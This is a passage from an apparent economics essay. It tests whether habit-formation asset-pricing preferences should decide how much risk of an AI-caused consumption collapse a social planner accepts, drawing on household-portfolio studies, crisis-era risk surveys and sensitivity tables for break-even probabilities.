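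But the published habit also makes some survivable collapses worse than extinction. At β = 0.89, with the individual conversion, the discounted loss from extinction is about 900 years of today's disutility. The loss from a one-third collapse in consumption is about 1,300 years under the left-limit rule, so the planner would prefer immediate extinction. A collapse is as bad as extinction when consumption falls by 32 per cent under that rule, or by 15 per cent under the continuous-limit rule. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the corresponding falls are 39 and 17 per cent.

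These rankings are not believable. There is no sign that most people who lived through the deepest falls on Barro's list would have preferred not to be alive. Most of those falls took several years, but the earlier five-year example shows that spreading a fall out doesn't fix the problem. With a curvature of 5, extinction is again much worse than a one-third collapse, as one would expect.

The habit has less effect on how the planner values moderate losses when the planner compares them with deaths, as Martin and Pindyck do. With the published habit, the individual conversion and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the immediate death of 1 per cent of the population is as bad as a sudden fall of 15 per cent under the left-limit rule and 9 per cent under the continuous-limit rule. Under power utility, the equivalent fall is 11 per cent. The figures are close because the habit raises the value of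 life and the harm of the fall by similar amounts.

The agreement does not hold for deeper falls. A one-third fall in consumption is as bad as the death of 4 per cent of the population under power utility, but 29 per cent with the habit and the left-limit rule.

### Insight or misuse?

Economists have used asset prices before to measure the harm from economic instability, and have found it to be large. Robert Lucas, using standard preferences, argued that eliminating fluctuations would bring only small gains. *Measuring the Cost of Economic Fluctuations* (Melino, 2006) starts from his argument and shows that preferences fitted to asset returns lead to very different conclusions.

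Some of this evidence doesn't require a habit. In *Using Asset Prices to Measure the Cost of Business Cycles*, Alvarez and Jermann (2004) measure what people would pay for a marginal reduction in fluctuations, without fully specifying their preferences. They prove that this price, per unit of reduction, is an upper bound on the value of removing all fluctuations. A planner considering an AI gamble, however, would be adding risk. If each further unit of risk does more harm than the last, the market price is only a lower bound on the harm, and she would need an upper bound to accept the gamble.

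Lopez (2023), in *Welfare Implications of Asset Pricing Facts*, uses a Campbell–Cochrane habit to choose between policies. He first estimates from 1994–2018 option and bond prices how much people dislike uncertainty at different horizons. On average, they would give up about half a percentage point of next year's consumption growth to eliminate the uncertainty about it. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, this rose to between 2 and 3 points.

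Lopez then adds the habit to a standard central-bank model in which firms change prices only slowly. The new model reproduces this pattern. The best policy in the new model is to put stable consumption ahead of stable inflation, and the gain from doing so is equivalent to 25 per cent more consumption. In the standard model, stable inflation is the best policy or close to it.

This is the nearest published precedent for the AI calculation, and it supports the idea that habits should change policy. It also supports the dependence on recent events, since people in Lopez's data paid more for safety in recessions. But Lopez studies ordinary risks, where next year's consumption is uncertain by a few per cent, well within the range where the habit rule has some connection to data.

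Lopez can also choose parameters so that the habit affects asset prices and welfare, while output, consumption and inflation behave almost exactly as they do with power utility. His model therefore avoids the complaint that habits distort the rest of the economy, but it also means we can't tell from data on output and inflation whether the habit is real.

Otrok (2001), in *On Measuring the Welfare Cost of Business Cycles*, complains that researchers who found large welfare costs had barely constrained their preference parameters. He requires preferences to be consistent with observed fluctuations in a business cycle model, and finds much smaller costs. His complaint applies only partly to Campbell and Cochrane, who fitted their parameters to market data, but it applies fully to S ratios of 0.002 or less, where no data constrain the habit rule.

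Campbell and Cochrane themselves raise a more basic objection in their 2015 reply. Adding any function of average consumption to people's utility leaves asset prices unchanged. No individual can affect the average, so the extra term doesn't alter what anyone buys, saves or pays for shares. But it can change whether a policy makes people better off.

For example, a term that made life more bearable whenever average consumption was below today's level could cancel the extra harm of the collapse. People who help each other more in hard times might have such preferences. The planner's p* for a one-third fall would then rise from 0.2 per cent back to 43 per cent, but share prices would not change. A different term could push p* below 0.2 per cent. We therefore can't infer any of the break-even probabilities in this section from share prices, however well the habit model fits those prices. The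 same objection applies to Lopez's 25 per cent.

The same problem applies to power utility, because one could add the same term to it. Its results are less extreme only because its formula stays well behaved when consumption falls by a third. Using either model for the AI decision requires the extra assumption that people's welfare includes only what explains their behaviour in markets.

The results depend on that assumption to different degrees. A habit with a curvature of 5 to 10 lowers the acceptable chance of a one-third collapse from 43 per cent to between 3 and 26 per cent, depending on the habit's strength and the jump rule, and does so for a reason people would recognise. The published habit's figure of 16 per cent for a 10 per cent fall is already doubtful, because the two jump rules give answers that differ by a factor of nearly four. The published model can't value a one-third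 fall, so a planner can't rely on its figures for one.

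## Judging whether these preferences should guide the decision

A planner who relies on the habit model accepts that people become more averse to risk as their consumption falls towards their habit, and that the model's utility function measures how well off they are. Economists have tested the first claim against the behaviour of individual households, and the results are mostly unfavourable. The second is harder to check, because even a theory that explained share prices perfectly might not measure how well off people are.

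### What households do when their wealth changes

Suppose a household has $100,000 in savings. It keeps $50,000 in safe assets, enough to guarantee its accustomed way of life, and puts the other $50,000 in shares. If its savings grow by 10 per cent and its habit doesn't change, it still needs only $50,000 in safe assets and can now hold $60,000 in shares, or 54.5 per cent of its savings. Under power utility it would keep 50 per cent in shares.

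In *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (2006, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008), Brunnermeier and Nagel looked for this pattern in a survey that followed American families between 1984 and 2003. For households that owned shares at the start and end of a two- or five-year period, they compared the change in savings with the change in the proportion held in shares. In the data up to 1999, a household whose savings grew by 10 per cent went from 50 per cent in shares to 49.87 per cent. In the later data the effect was positive but also tiny. Large changes in wealth had no more effect than small ones.

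Errors in the survey could hide a real effect. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore repeated the test using only the part of each change in wealth that they could predict from inheritances and changes in income, which come from separate survey questions. The estimates became less precise, but the effect the habit model predicts still did not appear.

A better reason to be cautious about this result is that most households hardly managed their portfolios. The proportion in shares drifted up when share prices rose and down when cash came in, and few households did much to correct it. A portfolio that its owner ignores reveals little about her current attitude to risk. Brunnermeier and Nagel allowed for slow reactions by looking at what households did in the following two or five years, but even their largest estimate implies that 10 per cent growth in savings eventually raises the proportion in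 shares from 50 to only 50.4 per cent.

Wealth did affect whether people owned any shares. A 10 per cent rise in savings made a household without shares about one percentage point more likely to buy some. But we would also expect this from people with power utility if owning shares takes a fixed amount of time or money, since that amount matters less to someone with more to invest.

Studies of other data mostly agree. Early tests compared rich and poor households at a single date, so they had to assume that cautious people were no more likely to be rich or poor than anyone else. Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, avoided this assumption by following the same households over time, and found that changes in financial wealth had a small and statistically insignificant effect on the proportion held in risky assets. Breunig and Freestone (2019) could not reject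 constant relative risk aversion among Australian households once they allowed for measurement error. For British households, Paya and Wang, in *Wealth fluctuations and investment in risky assets*, report that the result depends on the measure used. A household's income can also affect how much it holds in shares, and households that lose the most may react differently from the rest. An average over all households can then hide a habit, and there is some evidence of this in the American survey too.

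Evidence from what people spend, or say they would risk, is also divided. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite Dynan (2000), who found no sign in household spending that households form habits based on their own past consumption, and Ravina (2005), who found support for habits in credit card purchases. They also cite Sahm (2006), who found that changes in people's wealth did not change their answers to the same American survey of hypothetical gambles that Barsky and colleagues used.

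None of these studies tests the Campbell–Cochrane model directly. That model describes an average person, whereas Brunnermeier and Nagel had to remove anything that affected all households in the same year, because households can't all buy more shares at once. If they all become more willing to take risks together, share prices rise and portfolios stay much as they were. But a single household's wealth varies much more than the nation's consumption does, so if habits work as the model says, their effects should be easiest to see in household data.

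### Clients of an Italian bank before and after 2008

*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compares the same people's answers to questions about risk before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers used a survey of an Italian bank's clients from the summer of 2007 and asked 666 of those clients two of its questions again in June 2009. They could also see these clients' portfolios in the bank's records.

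One question asked how much financial risk the clients were willing to take. The share who wanted no risk, even if that meant a low return, rose from 16 to 43 per cent. The other question described a gamble with an even chance of winning 10,000 euros or nothing, and asked what guaranteed sum they would take instead. The average client gave up 973 euros of the gamble's expected value in 2007 and 2,215 euros in 2009. For the median client, the figure rose from 1,000 to 3,500 euros. Because the question stated the odds, gloomier forecasts for the stock market can't explain the change.

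After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, clients who had become more cautious on the first question also sold their risky assets faster, at 5.2 per cent a month compared with 2.1 per cent for the others. Guiso and colleagues estimate that risk aversion about doubled, which in a simple model is enough to halve share prices. In the published habit model, consumption would have to be 3 to 4 per cent below expectations for local curvature to double.

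People became more cautious whether or not anything had happened to them, which is difficult to explain with the habit model, although the evidence so far fits it well. Among the 295 clients who lost no money in the crash, the sum given up rose from 649 to 2,260 euros, as large an increase as in the rest of the sample. Government employees and pensioners, whose incomes were safe, changed as much as everyone else. In an earlier version of the work, Guiso and colleagues also reported that the changes did not seem to be correlated with consumption habit.

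They suspected that fear was the cause and tested this on students. Some watched five minutes of a horror film in which a man is tortured in a basement. They gave up 27 per cent more of the gamble's expected value than the others did, and the whole effect came from students who disliked horror films. Guiso and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2015) in which financial professionals who read about a stock market crash became more risk averse and more fearful, although they had lost nothing.

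The evidence has weaknesses. The clients' answers to the two questions were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 in 2007, and about a third of the clients seemed to prefer the gamble to its expected value, which suggests that some of them misunderstood it. An experiment can show that fear makes people cautious, but not that fear made the Italian clients more cautious. Weber and colleagues (2013) surveyed customers of a British online broker from September 2008 to June 2009. They took less risk as the crisis went on, but their attitudes to risk did not change. Guiso and colleagues point out that the British survey began when markets were already in trouble, so it may have missed the change.

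The studies suggest that people become more risk averse in a crisis, as Campbell and Cochrane assumed, but probably not mainly because their own consumption is close to its habitual level. Part of this added caution may be a passing mood, which is a further reason not to let the state of the economy determine how much risk a planner accepts.

### The same prices from different people

Cochrane's retrospective suggests a defence of the model against the household studies. He argues that many accounts of individual behaviour can produce the same pattern in the economy as a whole, and that rival theories of share prices, including Wachter's theory of a changing chance of disaster, are very similar. In each, people fear some bad state of the economy as well as low consumption itself.

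One of Cochrane's examples is a model by Gârleanu and Panageas, in which nobody's attitude to risk ever changes. Bold investors own most of the shares, so they lose the most when prices fall, and cautious investors then account for more of the economy. The market's risk aversion, γ_m, follows from

1/γ_m = (share of consumption of the bold)/γ_bold + (share of the cautious)/γ_cautious.

If the two groups consume equal amounts, and the bold group has a γ of 2 and the other a γ of 10, the market behaves as though everyone had a γ of 3.3. If a crash cuts the bold group's share of consumption to 40 per cent, that figure rises to 3.8. An economist who saw only prices would conclude that people had become more risk-averse, even though neither group's γ had changed.

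Debt can have similar effects. If X is the amount a person must repay, rather than her habit, she takes fewer risks as her income falls towards X. In good times people gradually borrow more, so X follows consumption upwards. Cochrane doubts that debt is the whole explanation, because people close to bankruptcy may gamble more, and because one person's debt is another's asset.

This is a persuasive defence of the model's account of prices, but it creates a new problem for a planner, because theories that imply the same prices can imply different harms from a collapse. If X is debt, a government can reduce the harm by writing off some of it after the collapse, at the creditors' expense, whereas nobody can lower a habit by decree. In the Gârleanu–Panageas model there is no extra dread to count, and the harm depends on how the losses are divided between the bold and the cautious. These differences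 could change p* a lot without changing share prices.

Prices also can't separate how bad investors think a disaster would be from how likely they think it is. An example is insurance that pays one unit if consumption suddenly falls by 10 per cent next year. Ignoring discounting, its price is the probability of the fall multiplied by the ratio of marginal utility after the fall to its normal level. With the published habit and the left-limit rule, marginal utility rises to 40 times normal, so a 0.1 per cent chance of the fall gives a price of 0.04. Under power utility with γ = 2, marginal utility rises to only 1.23 times normal, so the same price implies a 3.2 per cent chance.

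Cochrane suggests that investors asked in surveys what they "expect" may also give a probability already weighted by how much the outcome would hurt, which is often more useful for making decisions. If AI researchers do the same when asked for the chance of a catastrophe, a planner who compares their answer with p* counts the harm twice, because p* already includes it.

### Why prices can't settle what a collapse would cost

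As Campbell and Cochrane pointed out, a term in average consumption can change welfare without changing any price. An example shows how such a term can reverse the decision about AI. Write a person's full utility as

−1/(C − X) + v(C̄),

where C̄ is average consumption and v is any function at all. No purchase of hers can change C̄, so v is the same whether she buys or not, and it has no effect on the price she will pay for a share.

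A planner can't ignore v, because accepting the AI changes C̄ for everyone. Take the 10 per cent collapse under the left-limit rule, with a 20 per cent chance of happening. Refusing is worth −7.38, in years of today's disutility. Now suppose that v is zero unless average consumption drops below today's level, and that after a collapse it adds 5 to the discounted total. Accepting is then worth

without v: 0.8 × (−4.62) + 0.2 × (−21.96) = −8.09, so the planner refuses;

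with v: 0.8 × (−4.62) + 0.2 × (−21.96 + 5) = −7.09, so she accepts.

Share prices, interest rates and everyone's saving are identical in both lines.

Campbell and Cochrane raised this possibility to defend their model against Ljungqvist and Uhlig's criticism, since a suitable v would also cancel the apparent benefit of destroying output. On this defense, the model can still be a theory of share prices, but a good fit to those prices no longer shows that its utility function measures welfare.

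A collapse could also be worse under the true v than the habit model implies. A fall in average consumption could bring crime, closed schools or the breakdown of democratic government, which would hurt even people whose own income was safe. The planner has to look for evidence on such effects outside financial markets. She could test whether people in deep recessions report lower life satisfaction than people with the same income in better times, or look at what voters will give up for policies that make slumps less likely.

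### Counting the pain of losing what one is used to

One argument for including habits is that people organise their lives around what they expect to have. A family that spends $100,000 a year might have committed $60,000 of it to a mortgage, a car loan and school fees. If its income falls by a third, it has $6,667 left for everything else, a sixth of what it had before. This family may lose its home, even if a poorer one manages well on $66,667. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that mortgage payments can act like a habit because moving house is costly. Commitments of 60 per cent of income correspond to a local curvature of 5, close to the values that remain when one calibrates habits and historical disasters together.

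Another argument is that a planner should respect people's own view of their lives. If they dread a fall more than they look forward to an equal rise, she needs a good reason to overrule them. The household evidence doesn't refute this argument, because that evidence concerns how dread changes with wealth and provides little information about how much people would suffer in a collapse.

On the other hand, some of what people are used to hardly seems worth protecting. Cochrane illustrates the habit model with a remark he overheard from a hedge-fund manager's wife: "I'd sooner die than fly commercial again." A planner might reasonably give such a loss less weight than a loss of food or medicine, and could measure surplus from a fixed level of basic needs instead of from habit. If basic needs were a tenth of today's average consumption, local curvature would be 2.2, close to its value under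 power utility.

The more common argument for giving habits less weight is that people adapt. The habit model already accounts for this, because the habit falls after a collapse. If a planner then lowers the model's estimate of the harm because people will get used to being poorer, they count adaptation twice.

She might still decide that the pain of adjusting matters less than lasting losses. We can see how much this affects the decision by splitting the harm of a collapse into the permanent loss under power utility and the extra harm while the habit adjusts, then giving the extra harm a weight between zero and one. The table shows new calculations of p* for γ = 2, β = 0.89 and the left-limit rule.

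| Weight on the harm while people adjust | 10% fall, published habit | One-third fall, published habit | One-third fall, curvature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (power utility) | 77% | 43% | 43% |
| 1% | 74% | 14% | 43% |
| 10% | 56% | 2% | 40% |
| 50% | 26% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 100% | 16% | 0.2% | 26% |

The calibration of the habit matters more here than the moral question of how much the pain of adjusting should count. With the published habit, even a planner who counts that pain at a hundredth of its value becomes three times as cautious about a one-third fall in consumption. With the weaker habit, planners who disagree completely about the ethics of adaptation can still reach fairly similar answers.

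Whatever weight she chooses, she should treat gains the same way as losses, because people get used to being richer as well as poorer. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, some of the pleasure would come from having more than before, and that part would fade. Counting that pleasure in full while dismissing the pain of a sudden loss as temporary would be inconsistent. The main habit results avoid this inconsistency by letting the reference growth rate rise after success.

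A loss can also keep harming people after they have adapted to it. People can stop complaining about bad hospitals and still die earlier because of them. Children who miss several years of school may never know what they lost. The habit model captures this lasting harm only through the lower level of consumption.

The losses and gains also fall on different people. Those alive at the time of a collapse would bear nearly all the pain of adjusting, while much of the benefit of faster growth would go to people who are children now or not yet born. Someone born ten years after a collapse would not miss the old standard of living, because they would never have had it. A planner who adds up everyone's utility ignores who bears the loss, and the living could fairly object that they are being asked to risk their way of life mainly for others' benefit.

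If people feel afraid for years because an AI might cause a collapse, the planner should count that fear as a harm, even if the collapse never comes. But she should not assume that frightened people's choices between gambles show how badly they would suffer if they lost. The students who watched the horror film became more cautious about gambles to win money, though nothing about the money had changed.

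### From a 2 per cent recession to a fall of a third

In the published habit model, a 2 per cent shortfall in consumption doubles marginal utility. A planner who knew only this, even with certainty, would not know marginal utility after a one-third fall. If each further 2 per cent added the same amount to marginal utility, it would rise to 22 times normal. If each further 2 per cent multiplied it by the same factor, it would rise to 1.5 million times normal, which is the left-limit result. Both rules give the same figure for a 2 per cent recession, but their figures for the collapse differ by a factor of about 70,000.

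Postwar American consumption data can't show which is closer to the truth, because they include no fall close to this size. Campbell and Cochrane warn against judging simplified models by policy prescriptions "far beyond the range of phenomena for which they were developed", and this applies equally to using their model to justify refusing an AI.

Individual households sometimes lose a third of their income through unemployment, illness or business failure, so their behaviour may be the best available evidence on deep falls. It does not support the idea that risk aversion explodes, since the American households reacted no more to large changes in wealth than to small ones. But that evidence covers savings, not consumption, and it leaves out people who had sold all their shares, some of whom may have been the hardest hit. A household that becomes poor alone can also get help from relatives,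 charities and the state, all of which would be poorer in a collapse that struck everyone.

The planner therefore has to choose how to extend the model, and she can at least reject extensions whose implications nobody believes. The published habit fails that test for a one-third fall in consumption, because it implies implausible bond prices and an implausible ranking of collapse against extinction. A curvature between 5 and 10 passes more easily, though it still depends on a judgement about which disasters investors feared.

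### Six questions to ask about a break-even figure

Readers can use the questions below to find out what produced a given break-even probability for an AI collapse. Each example changes only one assumption. The figure for partial recovery is new and approximate.

| What to ask | Example of the difference it makes to p* |
|---|---|
| **Jump rule:** Does people's sensitivity to further losses change during a sudden fall? | 10% fall, published habit: 16% if it doesn't, 4% if it does |
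| **Reference growth rate:** Do people get used to fast growth? | 10% fall, published habit, left limit: 16% if they do, 24% if they don't |
| **Joint calibration:** Does the habit still fit share prices once investors also fear historical disasters? | One-third fall, left limit: 0.2% with the published habit, 26% with a curvature of 5 |
| **Discount rate:** How much less does utility count if it comes later? | 10% fall, published habit, left limit: 16% with β = 0.89, 44% at 2% a year |
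| **Recovery path:** How much of the loss do people regain, and how fast? | One-third fall, power utility, β = 0.89: 43% if the loss is permanent, about 55% if they soon regain 44% of it |
| **Value of life:** Does anyone die, and how does the calculation weigh deaths against consumption? | One-third fall, power utility, 2% a year: 57% if nobody dies, 38% if one person in twenty does |
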